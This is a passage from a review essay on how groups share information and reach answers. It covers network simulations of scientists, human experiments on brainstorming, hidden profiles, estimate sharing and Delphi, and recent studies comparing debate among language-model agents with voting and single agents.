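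The wheel resembles a group with a lead agent, or a forum with one post that everyone reads. Bala and Goyal had proved that an infinite line of agents who see only their neighbours will settle on the better option. This guarantee no longer holds if everyone can also see a small "royal family", whose bad luck can mislead the whole group at once. In Zollman's small groups, however, the total number of links mattered, and distributing them unequally made no difference.

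*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeats Zollman's simulations with a wider range of settings. Zollman had used an established method that succeeds 50% of the time and a new one that succeeds 50.1% of the time. With ten scientists and 1,000 trials each per round, the circle's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the new method's success rate was 51%, and it vanished at 52.5% and above. It also shrank when scientists collected more data per round or the group was larger. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, the circle was right in every run and the complete network in 99.12% of runs, but the circle took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network.

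Sparse networks therefore help only when good data are scarce. Rosenstock and colleagues find it odd to respond to a shortage of data by sharing less of it. They suggest instead that a group could require more evidence before it drops a method, or include members who are stubborn or who keep trying the less promising option. They also cite a model by Kummerfeld and Zollman in which agents try the apparently worse option at random. The circle did better when agents did this rarely, and the complete network did better when they did it often. Rosenstock and colleagues found that both effects fade when the better option is easier to recognise. They do not dismiss network effects altogether, partly because two experiments with people had found some evidence for them.

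The reply narrows Zollman's result without refuting it. An agent that uses only a few runs to compare two training methods that differ slightly may well be in the difficult range, where the result still holds. If the agent can do a hundred more runs, it is better to do them and share the data with everyone.

### Mavericks and followers

Zollman's scientists stay different because they see different evidence, but differences could also come from how scientists choose what to work on. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) represents a research topic as a grid of 101 by 101 squares. Each square is one approach, and its height represents how important that approach's findings can be. Most of the grid is flat, but it has two hills.

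Agents start on the flat part and can see which neighbouring squares others have visited. Followers move to a visited square if it is higher than their own, and otherwise try an unvisited one. Mavericks prefer unvisited squares as long as they are not losing height. Controls ignore everyone else. In the original simulations, ten mavericks found both summits in 99% of runs, after 80 steps on average. Ten controls found both in 95% of runs but took 6,075 steps, and ten followers never found both. Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers raised the share of valuable approaches the group explored from 17% to 28%. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks also help followers make progress, and they recommended a mixed group because being a maverick probably takes more resources.

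Much of this came from programming errors. Alexander and colleagues examined the code and found that controls on flat ground stood still 98% of the time. A lone follower went back and forth between two squares because the program accepted squares of equal height where the published rule required a greater one. Alexander and colleagues corrected both errors and ran groups of ten again:

| Strategy | Runs in which ten agents found both summits | Average steps in those runs |
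|---|---|---|
| Controls | 100% | 107 |
| Followers | 79% | 123 |
| Mavericks | 75% | 121 |

Agents that paid no attention to one another did best. Alexander and colleagues also recorded the progress of followers and mavericks separately in mixed groups, and found that the whole gain from adding mavericks came from the mavericks' own discoveries. When 50 mavericks joined 100 followers, the share of valuable approaches that the followers explored fell slightly, from 23% to 21%.

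Research agents may still benefit from communicating, despite the success of the controls. Experiments in this model use no resources, so it doesn't matter how often agents repeat each other's work. For agents that train models, duplicate runs are one of the main kinds of waste that communication can prevent.

Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, argues that the original model failed to show a benefit from mixed groups because of implausible modelling choices. In Thoma's alternative model, a group does gain from combining explorers, who look for new approaches, with extractors, who develop what others have found, provided that scientists are not too inflexible in choosing new topics or too ignorant of work unlike their own. The more flexible and informed they are, the more the division of labour helps. Thoma thus gives a reason for broad reading, which helps scientists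 decide where to go next, while Zollman gives a reason against it, since it can spread a shared mistake.

### Predictions for three ways of sharing

Designers of agent groups have begun to use these models. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a system with mavericks, followers and sceptics, whose members present their results at periodic conferences. The time between conferences lets the group test different approaches before everyone sees which one is ahead. It is still unclear how often agents should communicate. Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared their system with a less organised group with the same computing budget.

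The table applies the models to full broadcast, partial reading and periodic exchange. The entries for periodic exchange are mostly extrapolations, because agents in the models of voting, two methods and mavericks communicate either at every step or never.

| Model | Every agent reads everything at once | Each agent reads only a part | Agents work apart and exchange results periodically |
|---|---|---|---|
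| Voting with correlated errors | Verdicts become more alike; accuracy rises only if agents can check one another's reasons | Errors stay more independent | The vote before the first exchange is the most independent |
| Lazer and Friedman | Best results early, worse results later on rugged problems | Slower, with better results in the long run | Agents have time to improve a weak solution before they see the leader |
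| Zollman, with the limits that Rosenstock and colleagues found | Fastest; more often wrong if data are scarce and the methods nearly equal | Slower and more often right on such problems; only slower on easier ones | Each exchange pools more data, so one unlucky result counts for less |
| Mavericks and followers, with Thoma's revision | Agents can avoid duplicates and find work unlike their own | Agents may miss promising areas far from their own | Agents may duplicate work between exchanges |

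Several assumptions behind these predictions don't hold for research agents. The simulated scientists in Zollman's model start with random beliefs, and those in Weisberg and Muldoon's start in random places. But copies of one model start out much alike, and a sparse network can only preserve differences that already exist. Designers may therefore have to create the differences first, as Wen and colleagues did with deliberately vague starting points.

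Simulated agents also exchange very little. In Lazer and Friedman's model, an agent that copies a neighbour gives up its own solution, whereas agent A in the classifier example combined C's shared weights with its own rounding. If AI agents can combine ideas and explain why something worked, early sharing should help more than it does in the model. AI agents can also follow instructions to keep exploring after seeing a better result. A rule like Park and colleagues', under which an agent keeps one variation of its own, could preserve variety without withholding findings, much like the stubborn members Rosenstock and colleagues suggest.

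Other differences make sharing riskier. Zollman's scientists use Bayes' rule correctly and count each result once, while language models can fall into echo loops. Weisberg and Muldoon also assume that every finding is correct. Alexander and colleagues point out that if an agent wrongly reports a summit as worthless, mavericks may avoid it for a very long time because someone has already been there. A protocol that steers agents away from explored areas therefore needs some agents to repeat old experiments.

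## Experiments with human groups

The simulated scientists in the models follow fixed rules for copying one another and updating their beliefs, while people decide for themselves. An experiment with people can change one part of a protocol at a time: who has to wait, who knows what, who sees whose answers and how often. A result applies to AI agents only if whatever caused it in people also affects agents. Agents don't need to wait for a pause in the conversation or worry about embarrassing themselves, but they do copy one another and defer to what others have written.

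### Waiting for a turn

Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming, claimed in 1957 that the average person thinks of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Psychologists tested this by comparing groups that talk with "nominal groups", in which the same number of people work separately and the researchers pool their ideas, counting duplicates once. The comparison with k agents working apart follows the same logic. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 such experiments. Nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them, and the other four, all of which used groups of two, found no difference.

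Diehl and Stroebe then tested three explanations for the gap: people in a group may leave the work to others, fear criticism, or lose ideas while someone else is speaking. Students who expected to be assessed individually produced somewhat more ideas, but groups of four still produced only 32, compared with 84 from four people working alone. Fear of criticism reduced the output of people working alone, but a further experiment gave no clear evidence that it explained the gap.

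The last experiment isolated the effect of waiting. Sixty students in groups of four had 15 minutes to think of ways to reduce unemployment in Germany. Some sat in separate rooms with a panel of lights that showed when another member was speaking.

| Condition | Average number of different ideas per four people |
|---|---|
| Talking in one room | 56 |
| Separate rooms; wait while a light is on; hear the others | 38 |
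| Separate rooms; wait while a light is on; cannot hear the others | 46 |
| Separate rooms; ignore the lights and speak at any time | 103 |
| Working alone without lights | 106 |

Each condition had only three groups, but having to wait cut the number of ideas by about half or more, even when people couldn't hear what the others were saying. The groups in one room talked for only 73% of the session, so a lack of speaking time doesn't explain the drop. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that people can hold only a few ideas in short-term memory, so they stop developing new ones while they wait.

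If groups lose ideas mainly because people have to wait to speak ("production blocking"), they should lose fewer when everyone writes at the same time. *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, a meta-analysis by Mullen, Johnson and Salas (1991), found a larger loss when people spoke their ideas than when they wrote them down. In *Computer Brainstorms* (Dennis and Valacich, 1993), people typed at the same time and could read one another's ideas. Groups of six did about as well as six people working apart, and groups of twelve did better than twelve people working apart. However, Stroebe and Diehl concluded in a review of the field that even the best remedies had only brought groups level with people working alone.

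Production blocking has no close counterpart in agents. On a forum or in a shared workspace, they write in parallel. In a debate with a fixed speaking order they do wait, but the text in an agent's context doesn't fade in the meantime, so waiting slows the group but doesn't make it lose ideas. The comparison with nominal groups is still a reason for caution, because in most of these experiments, hearing other people's ideas didn't help enough to make up for the drawbacks of meeting.

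### Information that only one member has

A group can also fail because its members don't tell one another what they know. Stasser and Titus (*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, 1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points, four bad and four neutral. B and C each had four good points, four bad and eight neutral.

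In some groups, every member read all of this. In others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, a different two for each member. One version also gave every member all four of B's good points and only one of the bad ones. The four students still had all the information between them, and the instructions warned them that others might know things they didn't.

Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose A, compared with only 18% of the 38 groups with divided information. Discussion made the outcome slightly worse. In the version that favoured B, support for B rose from 61% of members beforehand to 75% afterwards. The seven groups with divided information that chose A had all, by chance, started with at least two members who preferred A.

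Psychologists call this design a hidden profile. Stasser and Titus explain the result in two ways. People mainly bring up facts that support the option they already prefer, and a fact that everyone knows has more chances to come up. If n members know a fact and each independently mentions it with probability p, the group hears it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.3, a fact that all four members know comes up 76% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows.

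*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies with 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best option than fully informed ones, whether they communicated face to face or by computer. More discussion doesn't help by itself. In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three picked the winner of a teaching award, and the quality of their decision depended only on how much unshared information they discussed. In an experiment reported in *Information sampling and group decision making* (Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues), groups that followed an advocacy procedure discussed more information, both shared and unshared, than groups without one.

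Both causes can exist in agents, and researchers have since tested language models with hidden profiles. The numerical cause doesn't depend on psychology. It applies to any group whose members each mention only some of what they know, including research agents with separate contexts and experiments. Agents have a remedy that people lack. An agent can copy its complete notes into a shared file in seconds, and a protocol could require this before any agent states a preference. The others would still have to read the notes, and an agent that opens only a few files could miss the decisive one.

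### Seeing other people's estimates

Groups often average their members' estimates, and it isn't obvious whether members should see one another's numbers first. A piece of algebra helps to separate the effects. If θ is the true value, bᵢ is member i's estimate and c is the average of all n estimates, then

(c − θ)² = (1/n) Σ(bᵢ − θ)² − (1/n) Σ(bᵢ − c)²

The group's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the diversity of the estimates. Suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess 60, 90 and 120. The average individual squared error is 700, the diversity is 600, and the group's squared error is 100. The three then see one another's guesses and move to 80, 90 and 100. The average individual squared error falls to about 167 and the diversity to about 67, so the group's squared error is still 100.

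Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) found something similar in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They paid 144 students in Zurich, in sessions of twelve, for accurate answers to six questions about geography and crime. Each student answered each question five times. Between answers, the students saw the group's average, all twelve estimates or nothing, depending on the question. Seeing others' estimates greatly reduced the diversity of their answers without significantly reducing the group's error.

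Lorenz and colleagues point to two further dangers. As the students' estimates converged, the true value ended up nearer the edge of their range. In the invented example, it starts well inside the range and ends at the upper limit. Someone who consults the group would therefore get a narrower range that is a poorer guide to the truth. The students also became more confident as they converged, although the group had not become more accurate.

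Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola got a more favourable result in 2017 with 1,360 people recruited online. They asked participants for estimates, such as the number of sweets in a jar, and placed some of the participants in networks of 40. Those in networks answered once alone and then revised twice, each time after seeing the average of their neighbours' estimates. In 13 networks where everyone had the same number of neighbours, the diversity of estimates fell by 43%, but individual error fell by 23% and the error of the group's average by 10%. A control group that revised without seeing other answers improved very little.

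The average improved because people with better first estimates changed them less, which pulled the others towards those estimates. In another 13 networks, one randomly chosen person had far more connections than the rest. These groups did not reliably improve, because the outcome depended on whether that person's first estimate pulled the group towards the truth or away from it.

Equal networks do not always produce better estimates. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people, including those of Lorenz and colleagues and of Becker's team. When a few people's first estimates were far too high, groups with more unequal influence did better. Those estimates distort an equal average, but a randomly chosen central person is unlikely to have made one of them. In the study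 by Lorenz and colleagues, for instance, the first guesses at Switzerland's population density averaged 2,644 people per square kilometre, but the true figure was 184. The geometric mean, which gives less weight to huge guesses, was 132. A group can therefore gain as much from a better way of combining answers as from a better network.

Agents also move towards answers they have read, so groups of agents lose diversity as human groups do. They may not improve as human groups do, because improvement requires the members who are right to hold on to their answers more firmly than those who are wrong, and copies of one model with a shared misconception may all be equally sure of it. The result for central members is a reason to have a lead agent withhold its own estimate until the others have written theirs.

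### Breaks between exchanges

In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) varied how often people saw one another's work. Groups of three had 17 rounds of up to 50 seconds each to look for the shortest route through 25 cities on a map. In some groups, members saw one another's latest routes in every round, in others every third round, and in others never.

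| | Constant contact | Contact every third round | No contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials in which the group found the shortest route | 33.3% | 48.3% | 44.1% |
| Average number of different routes tried | 21.4 | 27.5 | 30.5 |
| Average quality of all routes | High | High | Lower |

Groups with intermittent contact found the best route more often than groups with constant contact, and their average route was just as good. They also found the best route more often than groups without contact, but that difference could be due to chance. Compared with no contact, intermittent contact therefore raised the average without reducing the chance of finding the best route.

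Copying better routes doesn't fully explain this, because in groups with breaks, even the person who already had the best route improved most in rounds with contact. The others' routes were worse overall but contained correct sections that the best route lacked. With constant contact, the routes had become too similar for this to happen often. People in those groups more often had a nearly correct route, with 22 or 23 correct sections, but they improved it in only 2.9% of the rounds when they had one, compared with 8.9% in groups with breaks.

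In further trials, participants could reload their own best route with one click. This raised the average quality of routes but cut the number of different routes by 20 to 29%. All three kinds of group now found the best possible route in 38 to 39% of trials. Saving one's best route had much the same effect as constant contact, because people kept returning to the same solution.

The same cause applies to agents that start from the best version so far. A shared workspace with a score table and a file for the current best program gives agents both constant contact and saved solutions, and people explored least when they had both. Designers could hide other agents' code for a few attempts at a time, or have agents start some attempts from scratch. How long these breaks in contact should be is unknown. The experiment used one type of puzzle and groups of three. Bernstein and colleagues expect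 breaks to have no benefit on problems so simple that they need little exploration, or so irregular that parts of one solution are useless in another.

### Fast and slow networks

In Lazer and Friedman's simulations, networks that spread solutions slowly did better in the long run on rugged problems. Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, tested this prediction with people in 256 online experiments. Groups of 16 searched a hidden landscape for oil, and each player saw where a few neighbours had drilled and how much they had earned. The networks differed in how many steps a good find needed to reach everyone. Networks that needed fewer steps did better, even on landscapes where slow networks were expected to have the advantage.

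Mason and Watts attribute this to the players' decisions. Unlike the simulated agents, people weighed copying against exploring further, and the network affected how they chose.

Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Network Structure Improves Collective Learning*, found the opposite in 16 competitions in which data scientists looked for better statistical models. Slow networks produced better average solutions and better best solutions every time. Participants adopted only solutions that scored better than their own, which is close to the rule in Lazer and Friedman's model. The task was also much closer to AI research than simulated oil drilling is.

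Differences in how people copy could reconcile the two results. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *What Makes Groups Successful?*, well-connected networks do better when members adopt the solution most others propose, while less connected ones do better when members copy the most successful individual. In a more recent model, described in *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), fast networks do better if members combine their perspectives, and slow ones do better if members mainly copy.

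Agents copy one another, but their instructions can influence how. An agent that must always continue from the top entry in a score table resembles Brackbill and Centola's data scientists, and a team of such agents may benefit from slower sharing. Agents that combine a peer's idea with their own have less need for slower sharing. The network and the copying rule therefore have to suit each other.

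### The Delphi method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get forecasts from experts without a meeting. Each expert answers a questionnaire privately. A facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary, usually the median and the spread, sometimes with reasons for unusual answers. The experts revise their answers, and after a few rounds the facilitator takes the median as the group's forecast. Anonymity is supposed to stop senior or talkative people from dominating, and it lets experts change their minds without embarrassment.

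Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed the experiments in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*. Delphi was more accurate than the average of independent answers in twelve studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. Compared with groups that met and talked, it was more accurate in five comparisons and less accurate in one, with two ties. Many of these studies used students and general-knowledge questions rather than experts and real forecasts, so they are a limited test of the method as organisations use it.

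Anonymity doesn't remove social influence. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, a laboratory test of a version of Delphi, found that participants influenced each other substantially even on purely logical questions. The group's final accuracy depended heavily on whether a question was tricky, meaning people were likely to answer it confidently but wrongly. Most of the learning came from people who had admitted they were undecided.

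The debate procedure of Du and colleagues closely resembles Delphi, but its agents read full answers rather than a statistical summary. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021) found that people's estimates improved by similar amounts whether they saw everyone's estimates or only the average. For numerical questions, a short summary could therefore save agents a lot of reading. An average is less useful for research claims, because it can't show that one agent has found an error in the code.

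Part of the reason for anonymity doesn't apply to agents, because they have no careers to protect. But a label such as "lead agent" or "expert reviewer" is text in the context and can affect how much weight a model gives to an answer, and removing it has no downside. Tricky questions are a bigger problem for agents than for people, because copies of a model are likely to find the same ones tricky.

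### Mathematics in blog comments

The Polymath project tested whether a public forum could produce original research. In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to work together on a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. Roughly, the theorem states that filling a fixed share of the squares on a noughts-and-crosses board with enough dimensions always produces a complete line. Mathematicians already had a proof, but it relied on advanced methods from another field, and Gowers wanted an elementary one.

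Gowers asked participants to post ideas as soon as they had them, even ones that might turn out to be foolish, rather than work on long arguments alone. Comments were numbered so that others could refer to them, and a wiki held the results. After 37 days, Gowers announced that the group had probably solved the problem. By then, 27 people had written about 800 substantial comments. The participants later published the proof under the name D. H. J. Polymath.

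Polymath fixed the channel and the size of the contributions but not the steps of the work. It also kept its failed attempts public, which few mathematics papers do. It is limited evidence because nobody gave the same problem to 27 mathematicians working separately, and the participants included some of the best in the field. Several later Polymath projects stalled. Polymath8, one of the most successful, had something close to a scorer because its goal was to reduce a bound on the gaps between prime numbers. Participants lowered the bound from 70 million to 246, partly by using a new method from James Maynard.

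The project worked partly because its members knew different things, so a half-formed remark by one could remind another of a useful technique. Copies of one model differ much less in what they know. They can also produce any number of half-formed remarks, so the rule that helped cautious mathematicians could fill a forum of agents with weak ideas. Agents may instead need a rule that requires them to test an idea before posting it.

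### Collective intelligence as a trait

Individual intelligence tests rest on the observation that people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for the same pattern in groups. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. In the first of two studies, a single factor accounted for 43% of the differences in performance between groups.

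This factor correlated only weakly (0.15) with the members' average intelligence. It was higher in groups whose members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and lower in groups where a few people did most of the talking (−0.41). If these results are right, how a group communicates matters more than how intelligent its members are.

Other psychologists dispute this. Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed the data and argued that the tasks were too weakly related to support a general factor. Bates and Gupta's *Smart Groups of Smart People* (2017) reported three studies in which individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and equal turn-taking made no difference. Riedl, Woolley and colleagues replied in 2021 with an analysis of 22 studies and 1,356 groups. They again found a common factor, which was more closely linked to how the groups worked together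 than to individual skill. Because several of these researchers had originally proposed the factor, their reply hasn't settled the dispute.

Agents that exchange text can't read faces, but they can participate unequally, for example when a lead agent writes most of the messages. If Bates and Gupta are right, a better model will usually help a team more than a better protocol, which matters when deciding how to spend a budget. The effects of members' ability and of how they communicate are hard to separate in human experiments because every group has different members.

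## Experiments on questions, ideas and short tasks

Researchers can give a group of agents the same question hundreds of times under different protocols, which is seldom possible with people. Most of these experiments use tasks that take minutes, such as exam questions, short programs and one-paragraph research ideas. The agents get no score while they work, and the researchers grade the answers afterwards against a known solution or with another model as judge. Many of the models are small or a few years old, so the results may not hold for the agents that now do research.

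### One model or several agents

In 2023, researchers proposed solo performance prompting, in which one model invents several characters suited to a task, writes a discussion among them and then gives an answer. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) retested the method on programming problems with Qwen-3 8B, a small model. With this method, the model solved 84.7% of the problems, compared with 83.5% when it reasoned step by step, but it used eleven times as many output tokens. Five of the study's six scores for GPT-4o mini are identical to those for step-by-step reasoning, which looks like a copying error.

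The main experiment in the same study compared two ways of running workflows designed for several agents, in which one agent might write code and another review it. In the first, each agent was a separate call to the model. In the second, a single model played all the roles in turn within one conversation. With workflows from the study's own design method, the single conversation did as well as the separate calls or slightly better on all six benchmarks. With workflows from an older method, AFlow, it did worse on four of the six, by up to 3.7 percentage points. The largest drop was on questions that require combining facts from several documents, where the single conversation also cut the estimated cost from $1.44 to $0.53. This estimate assumes that the provider stores and reuses all the earlier computation.

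A short proof explains why the two versions give such similar results. If all the agents are the same model and each reads the whole history so far, both versions feed the same text to the same model, so their outputs follow the same distribution. The proof doesn't cover agents with different contexts, such as research agents that have each run their own experiments. It also covers only fixed workflows, not those in which agents choose what to write and read.

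A single model may also hold something like a discussion without being told to. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) had a judge model examine this working for 8,262 problems. The working often contained several voices that questioned and contradicted one another. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, asked and answered its own questions more often than DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base. The difference was 35 percentage points after adjusting for length.

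To test whether these voices matter, Kim and colleagues took a small version of DeepSeek-R1 and amplified a pattern of internal activity that normally occurs with expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, for example (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32. Its accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, but amplifying a random conversational pattern raised accuracy by only about four points more than amplifying a random non-conversational one. Amplifying the surprise pattern also made the model check its results nearly six more times per problem. Much of the gain may therefore come from checking rather than conversation.

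In another experiment, they first trained small models on solutions written as either dialogues or monologues, then rewarded them for right answers. After 150 steps, a Llama model that had started with dialogues reached 40% accuracy, compared with about 18% for one that had started with monologues. A Qwen model also learned faster after dialogues, but a version that skipped the first stage eventually caught up. None of these experiments included separate agents, but they suggest that a single reasoning model is harder for a group to beat than a single model was in 2023, because it may already provide some of the benefits of debate.

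*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared one agent with several kinds of agent group on questions that require a chain of facts. Every arrangement had the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to work out its answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four models and two question sets.

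| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Agents that solve steps in sequence | Two debaters and an agent that gives the final answer | Separate answers and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

With 100 tokens, the models hardly reason, so the first row means little. With 1,000, the single agent was clearly ahead, but its lead over debate almost disappeared with 10,000. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four models, even scored higher with debate than with a single agent on the harder set of questions (45.8% compared with 42.8%).

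Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with the data processing inequality, a result from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the messages that agents write from C. Then I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Messages can lose information about the answer but can't add any. The single agent benefits only if it can use all of C well. When they replaced 70% of the text with random tokens, the agents that worked in sequence did better than the single agent. When they only added irrelevant sentences, the single agent still did better. For research, the argument favours one agent as long as everything relevant fits in its context and it can find what it needs there.

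### Debate compared with a vote

A debate that ends in a vote combines several answers to the same question with communication between the agents. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the two in *Debate or Vote*. Five copies of a model answered each question on their own. The researchers then either counted these answers as votes or had the agents debate before voting. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks, in per cent.

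| Arrangement | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Five agents vote without debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Two rounds of debate through a central agent | 65.5 | 60.9 |

Voting without debate did best with both models, although it used only the first step of the debate and so needed less computation. The size of its lead depended heavily on the task. For Qwen, the whole lead came from arithmetic, where the vote was right 99% of the time and debate only 76%. On the other six benchmarks, Qwen averaged about 73% with either the vote or two rounds of debate. For Llama, the vote still led by more than two points when arithmetic was excluded.

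Choi and colleagues explain the result with the martingale model of debate. An agent's belief is a tally of points for each possible answer, and every answer it reads adds a point. Suppose an agent has three points for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so it gives the right answer with probability 0.6. It now reads five answers from agents like itself. On average three of them are right, which brings the tally to six against four and leaves the probability at 0.6. If all five happen to be right, the probability rises to 0.8, and if all five are wrong, it falls to 0.3. Over all possible outcomes, these changes cancel out:

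E[pₜ₊₁ | beliefs at time t] = pₜ

where pₜ is the agent's probability of answering correctly at time t.

A vote after a debate can be less accurate than a vote before it, even if the agents' average accuracy stays the same. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time. If the debate brings all five to the same answer, that answer is right only 60% of the time.

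In the model, agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them, so a sound argument has no more influence than a bad one. People who favour debate would reject this assumption. The experiments support it in part, since the average accuracy of individual agents stayed roughly flat from round to round. But on arithmetic, the accuracy of Qwen's vote fell to 67% after three rounds, below the 81% that one agent achieved alone. This is hard to reconcile with a flat average, and the agents seem to have persuaded one another to abandon correct answers on that task.

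Wynn and colleagues (2025) also studied how agents abandon right answers in a debate. A formula in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, shows when this does more harm than good. Let a be the probability that a round of debate corrects an agent that is wrong, and b the probability that it misleads an agent that is right. If a share p of agents is right before the round, that share changes by

(1 − p)a − pb

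Accuracy therefore falls when p is greater than a/(a + b). With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the threshold is 0.75. A group that is right 60% of the time improves to 66%, but one that is right 90% of the time drops to 84%, even though each agent is three times as likely to accept a correction as a mistake. In practice, a and b also depend on how many peers disagree with an agent, which the formula leaves out.

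Debate would improve if agents kept their right answers. Choi and colleagues tested this with a rule that an agent that had once given the right answer could not change it. After five rounds, Qwen's average accuracy reached about 83%. A real protocol can't use this rule, because it requires knowing the answers. The team then tried two practical substitutes, one in which agents kept any answer that matched the majority and another in which they copied the majority answer 30% of the time. Both improved debate, but neither reached the 76.9% accuracy of a simple vote. Both rules relied only on the majority opinion to identify right answers, and the vote already uses that information.

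When the agents were given different characters, debate did slightly better than a vote on medical exam questions but much worse on school mathematics. With a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer among the agents, two rounds of debate scored 84.2% on the medical questions, compared with 82.4% for a vote. With a similar mix of characters on the mathematics, debate scored 80.3% and the vote 93.7%.

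### Comparisons at equal cost

The votes in these experiments cost much less than the debates, since agents in a debate also read one another's answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi works out how many separate answers one could buy for the price of a debate. If K agents write in T rounds, including the first, the number is

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

where r is the length of an answer as a share of the question and answer together. With five agents, three rounds and r = 0.5, the debate costs as much as 35 separate answers.

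He then ran such a debate with Llama 3.1 8B on 250 difficult exam questions. The debate used about as many tokens as 22 separate answers and was right 56.7% of the time. A vote among 16 answers was right 58.1% of the time, but the difference could be due to chance. The agents' agreement was also less informative after the debate. They were unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five agents that never communicated. A research group that accepts a claim when all its agents agree would be wrong much more often after a debate.

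*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) found a similar pattern with 23 small models. Debate lost to or tied with a control that used nine separate answers. The models wrote about the same number of tokens in both, but counting the text they had to read, debate used 3.4 times as many. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), having an agent recheck its own work matched or beat debate among copies of one model, and debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens.

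Many earlier successes of agent groups came from comparing them with a single answer from a single model. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed nine studies to see how much this mattered. In 123 comparisons, the group had beaten a single answer, but in 53 of these the lead disappeared when the baseline was a vote or another way of combining several answers. Across all 474 comparisons that used such a baseline or a matched budget, the groups trailed by 4.2 percentage points on average and were ahead in only about a quarter. The nine studies are not representative, since six set out to check doubtful claims about agent groups.

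One of the nine, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) by Yubin Kim and colleagues, studied agents that use tools, comparing single agents with four kinds of group: agents that worked independently, agents with a central coordinator, agents that communicated directly, and a hybrid of the last two. As Tran and Kiela summarise it, groups with the same computing budget as a single agent helped mainly when the model was weak or the task hard, and the benefit shrank or reversed as models improved. According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, groups stopped helping once a single agent could succeed at a task about 45% of the time. Groups with a coordinator did better in only five of 18 comparisons on programming and command-line tasks with the same limit on steps.

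These findings fit the formula for debate, in which groups that are often right have more correct answers to lose. But the 45% threshold comes from benchmarks with known solutions. A single agent may almost never solve an open research problem, so the threshold is no reason to rule out a group there.

### When each agent has only part of the evidence

In most debate experiments, all the agents read the same question and have no other information. Communication can help them think for longer, but it can't give them new information about the answer. It should help more in hidden-profile tasks, because each agent knows something the others don't.

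Sajjadi Mohammadabadi built 200 hidden profiles with four candidates each. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B all saw four facts that favoured the same wrong candidate. Each copy also saw two of six other facts, which favoured the right candidate.

| Arrangement | Right choices |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the facts | 92.5% |
| Debate among agents with part of the facts | 18.2% |
| The same debate, but with messages about unrelated problems | 24.8% |
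| Vote among five agents with part of the facts | 7.7% |
| Random guessing | 25% |

Debate was more accurate than a vote but less accurate than guessing. Stasser and Titus found a similar gap between full and divided information among students. Collecting more votes lowered accuracy further, to 1% with 30 votes, which cost about as much as the debate. This is expected from Condorcet's theorem when most voters are wrong.

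All five agents mentioned all of their private facts in only 6% of the problems. They also reinforced one another's mistakes. Agents chose the wrong candidate that the shared facts favoured in about 79% of first answers. When an agent and its four peers all chose this candidate, the agent changed its answer only 4% of the time after reading their messages, but 63% of the time after reading messages about unrelated problems. The unrelated messages may have pushed the agent towards guessing, probably without helping it reason, but guessing was enough to do better than a debate that kept confirming the wrong answer.

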